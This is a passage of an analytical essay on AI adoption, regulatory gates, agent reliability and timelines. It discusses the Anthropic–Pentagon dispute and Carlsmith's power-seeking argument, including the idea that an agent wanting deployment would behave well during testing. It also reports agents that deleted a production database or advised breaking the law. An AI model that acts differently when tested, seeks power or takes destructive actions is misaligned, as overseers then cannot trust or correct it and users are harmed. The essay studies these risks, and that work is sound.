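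Anthropic's chief executive gave the company's reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", and that the department had turned down an offer to work together on making them more reliable. The company's objection to mass surveillance was mainly about civil liberties, so better performance wouldn't remove it.

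The department objected to a supplier limiting it beyond what the law requires. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military decisions. A department memo also warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. In late February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and in early March the department formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

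The courts have split. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation and ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. She found it undisputed that Anthropic can't access, change or shut down a model once the department has deployed it, and said the department was free to choose another supplier.

On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority took seriously the possibility that "overly constrained AI models" could shut down and cause a military operation to fail. Both sides' arguments were about reliability, since Anthropic feared that the model would make a bad decision and the department feared that it would refuse an order.

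On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Writing on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its supply chain.

After Anthropic's refusal, the department still had other AI suppliers. Hegseth had told the company in February that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. By June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, reports that the department added Grok and ChatGPT to its general AI portal in August, alongside Google's Gemini. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon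 Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found that the department had also asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates".

The refusal's effect on autonomous weapons is unknown, because none of this shows that the department has put a chatbot-style model in full control of a weapon. But one supplier's refusal can delay a use for long only if its competitors also refuse or their products are much worse. Reuters reports that Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, and the risk of similar losses gives other suppliers a reason to agree.

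### What the gates have in common

| Use | Who can refuse | Evidence they can demand | Who bears the cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis | State agencies | Test records, crash reports | Mostly the operator |
| Driver assistance | Buyers before sale, regulators afterwards | Crash reports | Mostly the driver |
| Reviewed medical software | The FDA | Usually similarity to an older product | Mostly patients |
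| Exempt medical software | The hospital | Whatever the vendor will share | Mostly patients |
| AI-written court filings | The judge, after filing | The cited decisions | The lawyer or litigant |
| AI in weapons | The department or the supplier | Their own tests | Soldiers and civilians |

Poor performance slowed adoption most where someone had the right to refuse a tool, could demand evidence of how it performed, and could hold the deployer responsible for its errors. Driverless taxis in California meet all three conditions. The agencies that can refuse them don't profit from the service, crashes are hard to hide, and there is no driver to blame. Cruise's service was shut down within weeks of a crash, while Waymo, which had a good record, kept expanding.

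Each of the other cases lacks at least one of the conditions. The FDA can refuse a device, but under the 510(k) route it mostly checks whether the device resembles an older one. Judges have clear evidence and the power to punish, but they see a filing only after the lawyer has used the tool. Anthropic knew its model well enough to judge it unfit for autonomous weapons, but it had no authority over what the department bought from anyone else.

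Supervision by a driver, doctor or lawyer often takes the place of a regulator's check, which lets an unreliable tool into use much sooner. How safe this is depends on how easily the supervisor can spot a mistake. A lawyer has time to look up a citation, but a driver may have only a second or two to notice that the car is steering towards a barrier.

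## What the record implies for AI timelines

A forecaster who says that AI will be reading mammograms by 2032 could mean at least four things: that software will be able to do the job as well as a radiologist by then, that clinics will have bought it, that radiologists will be following its advice, or that it will have changed something that matters outside the clinic, such as the cost of screening or the number of patients harmed. People call all of these dates "timelines" and often assume that they come in that order, because it would be strange to buy software before it could do the job.

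By 2008, radiologists were using computer-aided detection on most Medicare patients' screening mammograms, but it made little difference to how many cancers they found. Its poor performance limited the benefit but didn't hold back adoption. Harm can also come before wide adoption. The VA's new health record harmed patients in Spokane years before the department thought the system ready for the rest of its hospitals.

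### One tool with and without a gate

Suppose a tool is ready to sell in 2025 but isn't good enough for its task until 2032. Proving that it is good enough takes three years, and spreading through the field takes four. If a regulator requires proof before sale, the tool reaches its first buyers in 2035 and is in wide use by 2039. Without that requirement, it starts to spread in 2025 and is in wide use by 2029, three years before it is good enough.

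| | Regulator requires proof | No gate |
|---|---|---|
| First use on real cases | 2035 | 2025 |
| Wide use | 2039 | 2029 |
| Tool becomes adequate | 2032 | 2032 |
| Benefits begin, at the earliest | 2035 | 2032 |

A forecaster who assumes buyers wait for an adequate tool would add four years to 2032 and expect wide use in 2036. That date is three years too early for the field with the gate and seven years too late for the field without one.

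The right-hand column rests on the assumption that a weak tool spreads as fast as a good one, which may be wrong. Computer-aided mammography took about seven years to become routine in Medicare screenings. At that speed, the hypothetical tool would reach wide use in 2032, just as it became adequate, and an observer could easily conclude that buyers had waited for it to improve.

The field without a gate also benefits three years sooner in this example, because the tool is already installed when it improves. This is an argument for allowing weak tools early, but it has to be weighed against seven years of errors. The earlier benefit also depends on users switching to the better version when it comes out, which many users of Epic's sepsis model were slow to do.

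### Weighting fields by their gates

A forecaster could sort the fields in an economy by the kind of gate they have. Suppose, again with invented shares, that 20% of the work the tool could do is in fields where a regulator tests performance, 30% is in fields that need an approval that takes a year but doesn't test performance, and 50% is in fields with no gate.

| Type of field | Share of work | Wide use | Wide use if the tool is adequate in 2028 |
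|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator tests performance | 20% | 2039 | 2035 |
| Approval without a performance test | 30% | 2030 | 2030 |
| No gate | 50% | 2029 | 2029 |

The average date of wide use is 2031, but none of these fields reaches wide use that year, so the separate dates are more informative. If the tool becomes adequate four years sooner, the average date is less than a year earlier, because the lack of a better tool was delaying only a fifth of the work.

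Driverless taxis in California belong in the top row, and much of the medical software that the FDA clears belongs in the middle one. Police forecasting and most office software have no gate. A vendor can also move a product down the table by adding a human supervisor, as carmakers do when they sell driver assistance rather than driverless cars.

Governments can also loosen or drop a requirement for proof. The FDA, for example, loosened its policy on clinical decision software in January 2026. If there is a 5% chance each year that a government drops the requirement, it has only about a 60% chance of lasting ten years. If the government dropped it in 2028, the hypothetical tool would reach wide use in 2032 instead of 2039. Governments also add requirements, often after a disaster, so the adjustment could shorten or lengthen the timeline.

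### Decades of diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades, and safety is only one of their reasons. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute also draws on the economic historian Paul David's account of electricity. Nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, electric power had barely shown up in productivity figures. Factory owners gained little from it until they rebuilt their factories around production lines, which also meant changing how they hired, trained and organised workers. Narayanan and Kapoor see early signs of the same delay in generative AI. About 40% of American adults used it in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

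Narayanan and Kapoor expect unreliability to slow the adoption of AI in high-stakes work, where safety is the concern. In other work, they expect organisations to slow adoption however good AI gets. They write in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that they predict slow timelines because impacts will be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, and that a disappointing new model shouldn't make anyone more sympathetic to their view.

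The history of decision tools is mostly evidence against the safety argument, at least where no gate restricts adoption. It supports the argument about organisations fairly well. American cities dropped most of the new mailings that their own trials had shown to work, and hospitals adopted whatever their records supplier offered. But a hospital doesn't need to rebuild anything to switch on an alert. The history of electrification is therefore a better guide to when AI will raise output than to when organisations will start using it.

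*ai is not normal technology*, the LessWrong reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, objects that AI has more in common with social media, search and smartphones, which spread within years. In this view, slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about the technology. The reply also points out that a survey of adults misses companies that build AI into their own software. It concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. The comparisons with electric motors and smartphones don't help much with bad tools, though, because both technologies worked.

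Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, has a different objection. In a debate with Narayanan, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (Asterisk), Cotra said that they were asking almost opposite questions. Narayanan was asking when AI would have reached every job, which depends on the most conservative fields, such as medicine and law. Cotra was asking where the first explosive consequences would come from, and people who use AI to do harm, in particular, won't wait for regulators. In the invented economy above, AI would be in wide use in every field by 2039, but serious harm could come at any time from 2025.

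Cotra also worries that AI companies will use their systems almost entirely for their own research, so that people elsewhere see little change until the effects arrive all at once. Narayanan predicts that effects on the rest of the world will be gradual whatever happens inside the companies. But he says his views would change substantially if AI companies were seen giving their systems broad authority, including over large sums of money.

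An AI company that uses its own tool needs nobody's permission to do so, can see many of the mistakes in its own code, and loses out itself when an experiment fails. Its use of AI for research should therefore follow the tool's usefulness more closely than a police force's purchases do, and capable systems should come into wide use quickly. *ai is not normal technology* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has written about 90% of its own code. But an AI company bears only a small share of any danger to the public, so a system's usefulness to its engineers is little evidence that the system is safe.

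### Whether unreliability buys time

Some people expect slower progress because AI agents are unreliable, and small error rates do compound when a task has many steps. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a ten-step task without a mistake about 35% of the time. At 99% a step, the figure is about 90%, and at 99.9% it is about 99%. An agent can therefore look impressive in a short demonstration and still be useless for a long job.

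The final version of *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* covers 15 models released over 24 months, up to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, caused faults in the agents' tools and asked the agents how confident they were. One of the measures, outcome consistency, is

C = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded. A task that the agent always passes or always fails scores 1. Four successes out of five score 0.36, and three out of five score 0.04. An agent can therefore be consistent and useless, which is why the researchers measure consistency separately from accuracy.

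Consistency stayed low for all the models. Overall reliability improved moderately on a simulated customer service desk and hardly at all on a set of open-ended research tasks. However, recent models judge their own chances of success more accurately and break fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds remain their most common violation. These results come from only two benchmarks, and the developers have since released newer models.

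Rabanser and colleagues expect raising an AI agent's reliability from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as raising it from 99% to 99.9%. They therefore reject a straight-line projection of their results, which would reach perfect reliability in about three years. If each such step took two years, an agent now at 90% would need four years to reach 99.9% and eight to reach 99.999%. They think unsupervised high-stakes work requires reliability in that range.

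That gives a delay of four to eight years only if deployers wait. Rabanser and colleagues advise organisations to set minimum scores before letting an agent work unsupervised, but most of the police forces, hospitals and agencies that bought the older tools set no such minimum. The researchers' examples of agents going wrong come from live use, and include a Replit programming assistant that deleted a production database and a New York City government chatbot that told businesses to break the law.

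The researchers' argument is stronger when people can see the mistakes. Programmers can run code, notice that it fails and stop trusting the agent that wrote it. Narayanan told Cotra that tools for writing research reports were more useful than shopping agents, because a mistake in a report does less harm than a wrong purchase. Programming assistants have also spread widely despite their unreliability because a human reviews what they write. So unreliability probably does delay unsupervised use in work where users notice errors quickly and lose money because of them. In welfare or policing, where errors can stay hidden for years, the same failure rate may not cause any delay.

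### Systems that look good enough to deploy

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith considers the assumption directly in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report about much more powerful systems. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks such as science or military strategy, make plans, and understand how power would help them carry out those plans. Carlsmith sets out six premises that together imply that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He put the probability of this at about 5% in 2021 and at more than 10% a year later.

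Carlsmith begins with reasons for reassurance. If engineers couldn't build planes that reliably stay in the air, he writes, people wouldn't fly, and we wouldn't see constant crashes. If household robots kept killing cats, companies would struggle to make money from them. Unsafe products can also be very expensive for their makers. The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion directly. He concludes that nobody will intentionally deploy a system that is obviously useless.

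Carlsmith worries about systems that perform well in tests but would seek power in some situations the tests didn't cover. His third premise is that such systems will be much easier to build than safe ones, yet still "superficially attractive to deploy". People may deploy them because they misjudge the danger, because most of the harm would fall on others, because they want profit or prestige, or because they fear that a competitor will go first. The more organisations can build such systems, the more likely it is that at least one of them is careless. Carlsmith adds that competition doesn't always lead to unsafe products, and gives the drug industry as an example.

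These pressures closely match the terms in the rule for one buyer. Misjudging the danger lowers q, harm to others lowers s, and profit and prestige raise B. Decision tools have sold well under each condition, so the cases support this part of the argument. If anything, Carlsmith is too optimistic in expecting even very incautious organisations to test a system extensively before deploying it. Developers may do so, but many American hospitals haven't tested most of their predictive models for accuracy.

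AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) goes further and argues that people would deploy systems they knew to be dangerous. In one example, a client can hire a human lawyer for $10,000 or use an AI lawyer for $100. The client believes that such systems are gradually taking power away from humans and objects to this, but uses the AI lawyer anyway because it saves $9,900 and one more customer makes almost no difference to the outcome.

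In another example, a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that a new model is the one that threatens humanity. Even if this person values humanity's future ten times as much as their own career, the expected loss from continuing is a tenth of a career, and they might lose far more by cancelling the project. If cancelling would set them back half a career, they would have to value humanity's future at 50 careers or more to stop. Anyone who thinks a rival will build the model anyway has even less reason to stop.

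Most buyers of bad decision tools didn't know how bad the tools were, so they weren't knowingly accepting the harm. Officials in Australia and Michigan came closest to doing so, because they kept running Robodebt and MIDAS after they knew about errors. But they were harming other people and were in no danger themselves. Their behaviour is some evidence that people will impose a known harm on others for an institutional benefit, but hardly any evidence that people will run a small risk of destroying everyone, themselves included.

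The record of decision tools can't test most of the other premises, because a tool such as a sepsis alert has no goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes the claim that capable systems would seek power on a catastrophic scale. He argues that something can be useful for an agent's goals without the agent pursuing it at any cost. Money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other things. His argument is compatible with everything in the history of decision tools.

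The history has some bearing on whether people would correct a dangerous system in time. Carlsmith thinks that early, visible failures would help but that relying on them is overoptimistic. People may patch the behaviour without fixing its cause, and more capable systems may make fewer mistakes that people notice. Epic's sepsis model supports a mixed view, because a better version followed the bad results but many hospitals kept using the old one.

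### Where the comparison with narrow tools breaks down

Organisations seem likely to deploy flawed agents more readily than they did flawed scores and alerts, partly because a capable agent offers much more. Carlsmith imagines scientists breeding chimpanzees cleverer than humans, which will design vaccines in exchange for food but would take power if they got the chance. He expects that it would be very hard to leave them in the laboratory during a pandemic. Hospitals felt no such pressure to buy sepsis alerts. An agent that wanted to be deployed would also have a reason to behave well during testing, whereas a risk score can't detect that it is being tested. An agent's errors could therefore be harder to find than those in any of the cases from medicine or policing.

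Other differences suggest that people will be more cautious about adopting AI. A disaster caused by an AI system could harm the people who deployed it, their company and perhaps their families, so they would bear a much larger share of the losses than a welfare agency does when its software fails. Visible disasters also tend to bring in regulators, as they did in aviation, while the harm from most decision tools fell on scattered people who often didn't know that software had judged them. Many AI agents also do work that users can check immediately, which wasn't true of a score predicting whether a defendant would return to court.

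The sample is also skewed towards failures, and most of the detailed evidence comes from the United States, where hospitals, courts and police forces buy independently of each other. The history therefore gives forecasters a reason to doubt that buyers will wait for tools to perform well, but not a reliable estimate of how often they adopt tools that perform poorly.

### What businesses are doing now

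Current estimates of how many businesses use AI vary widely because surveys count different things. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares three surveys, and *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) adds a fourth, of nearly 6,000 executives. The Census Bureau figure below is the latest in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, the consultancy Kent Applied's chart of the official survey.

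| Source | Share using AI | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, September–October 2026 | 24.6% of US businesses | Use in any business function in the past two weeks |
| Ramp, September 2026 | 55.9% of US businesses in its payments data | Paying for an AI product that month |
| Yotzov and colleagues | 69% of firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | An executive says that the firm uses AI |
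| McKinsey, May–June 2026 | Nearly 90% of respondents' organisations | Regular use in at least one business function |

The Census Bureau's survey is the only one of the four designed to represent all American employers, most of which are small. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports a figure of 40.7% among businesses with 250 or more staff. The survey's results can't be compared with those from before November 2025, when the bureau stopped asking about AI in "producing goods or services" and started asking about any business function. In October 2026, following an executive order, the bureau also replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the survey, which may affect the answers too.

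High-stakes fields don't stand out as slow in these figures. In health care and social assistance, the share of businesses using AI rose from 18.1% in November 2025 to 27.6% in early October 2026, while the share of all businesses rose from 17.3% to 24.6%. But a clinic counts as a user even if it uses AI only to write advertisements. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that the most common uses across all sectors were sales and marketing (52% of users) and business strategy (45%), and that production and distribution were among the least common. Two-thirds of the businesses using AI used it only to help staff with their tasks, and 2% of firms had cut jobs because of it. About one business in ten answered the survey.

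This pattern fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that organisations start with minor tasks, but it would also appear if companies simply started where the software was easiest to use. Employers also don't always make the decision, because they can't refuse a tool they don't know their staff are using. At the end of 2025, about 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work, compared with 18% of firms (Allen, 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*). Part of that gap exists because large firms employ a lot of people, but Bonney and colleagues also found staff using AI in businesses that hadn't formally adopted it.

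The survey by Yotzov and colleagues shows how far apart the four dates can be. Most of the firms had adopted AI, and more than two-thirds of the executives used it regularly, but for an average of only an hour and a half a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on jobs or productivity over the past three years. The executives expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% over the next three. The software may have been too weak to help, or the firms may not have reorganised their work around it, as happened with electricity. A better model would help only with the first problem, and the survey data can't show which one the firms had.

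### What forecasts assume about performance

Many forecasts cover only what AI will be able to do. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about when AI will match human intelligence, as judged by performance in maths, physics and computer science exams. Forecasters gave it a 95% chance by 2040. A forecaster could be right about that without knowing when a hospital or court would use such a system, or whether one was already using something much worse.

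Businesses' own plans forecast AI adoption directly, and lately they have been fairly accurate. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that about 9% of American firms expected at the start of 2025 to be using AI within six months, and about that many were by the end of June. Earlier plans were too optimistic: TechInformed describes a US Bureau of Economic Analysis study in which firms in the third quarter of 2023 expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. More recently, adoption has exceeded businesses' plans. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) reports that in surveys up to May, 20% to 23% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months, and the share using it was above 23% by early October.

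The bureau asks businesses whether they expect to use AI but not how good they expect it to be, so we can't tell from the answers whether they would have planned differently for a worse product. Six months is also too short to test whether safety holds adoption back for decades. A more useful survey would ask the same managers about two versions of a tool, one less accurate, and then check what they bought.

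### Reading adoption backwards

Wide use does not prove that a system works, and how strong the evidence is depends on whether the field has a gate, such as a regulator that tests performance. Suppose a forecaster thinks a tool is equally likely to be good or bad, then learns that most of the field uses it. Without a gate, good tools might have a 60% chance of becoming that popular and bad ones a 50% chance, so the probability that the tool is good rises to only about 55%. With a regulator testing performance, the chances might be 50% for a good tool and 5% for a bad one, and the probability rises to about 91%.

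Investors and journalists often treat spending on AI tools as evidence that the tools bring a return. Benaich, himself an investor, warns against this inference. In McKinsey's survey, nearly nine in ten respondents worked at organisations that regularly used AI, but only 37% reported any increase in operating profit from it.

Low or falling use is also a poor guide to how good the models are. In September 2025, a chart by the investment firm Apollo showed that the share of large American companies using AI had fallen from about 14% to 12% over the summer. Companies appeared to be giving up on AI, but the models hadn't got worse. The share was around 30% by February 2026, mostly because the Census Bureau had broadened its question, and rose about ten more points by October with the wording unchanged.
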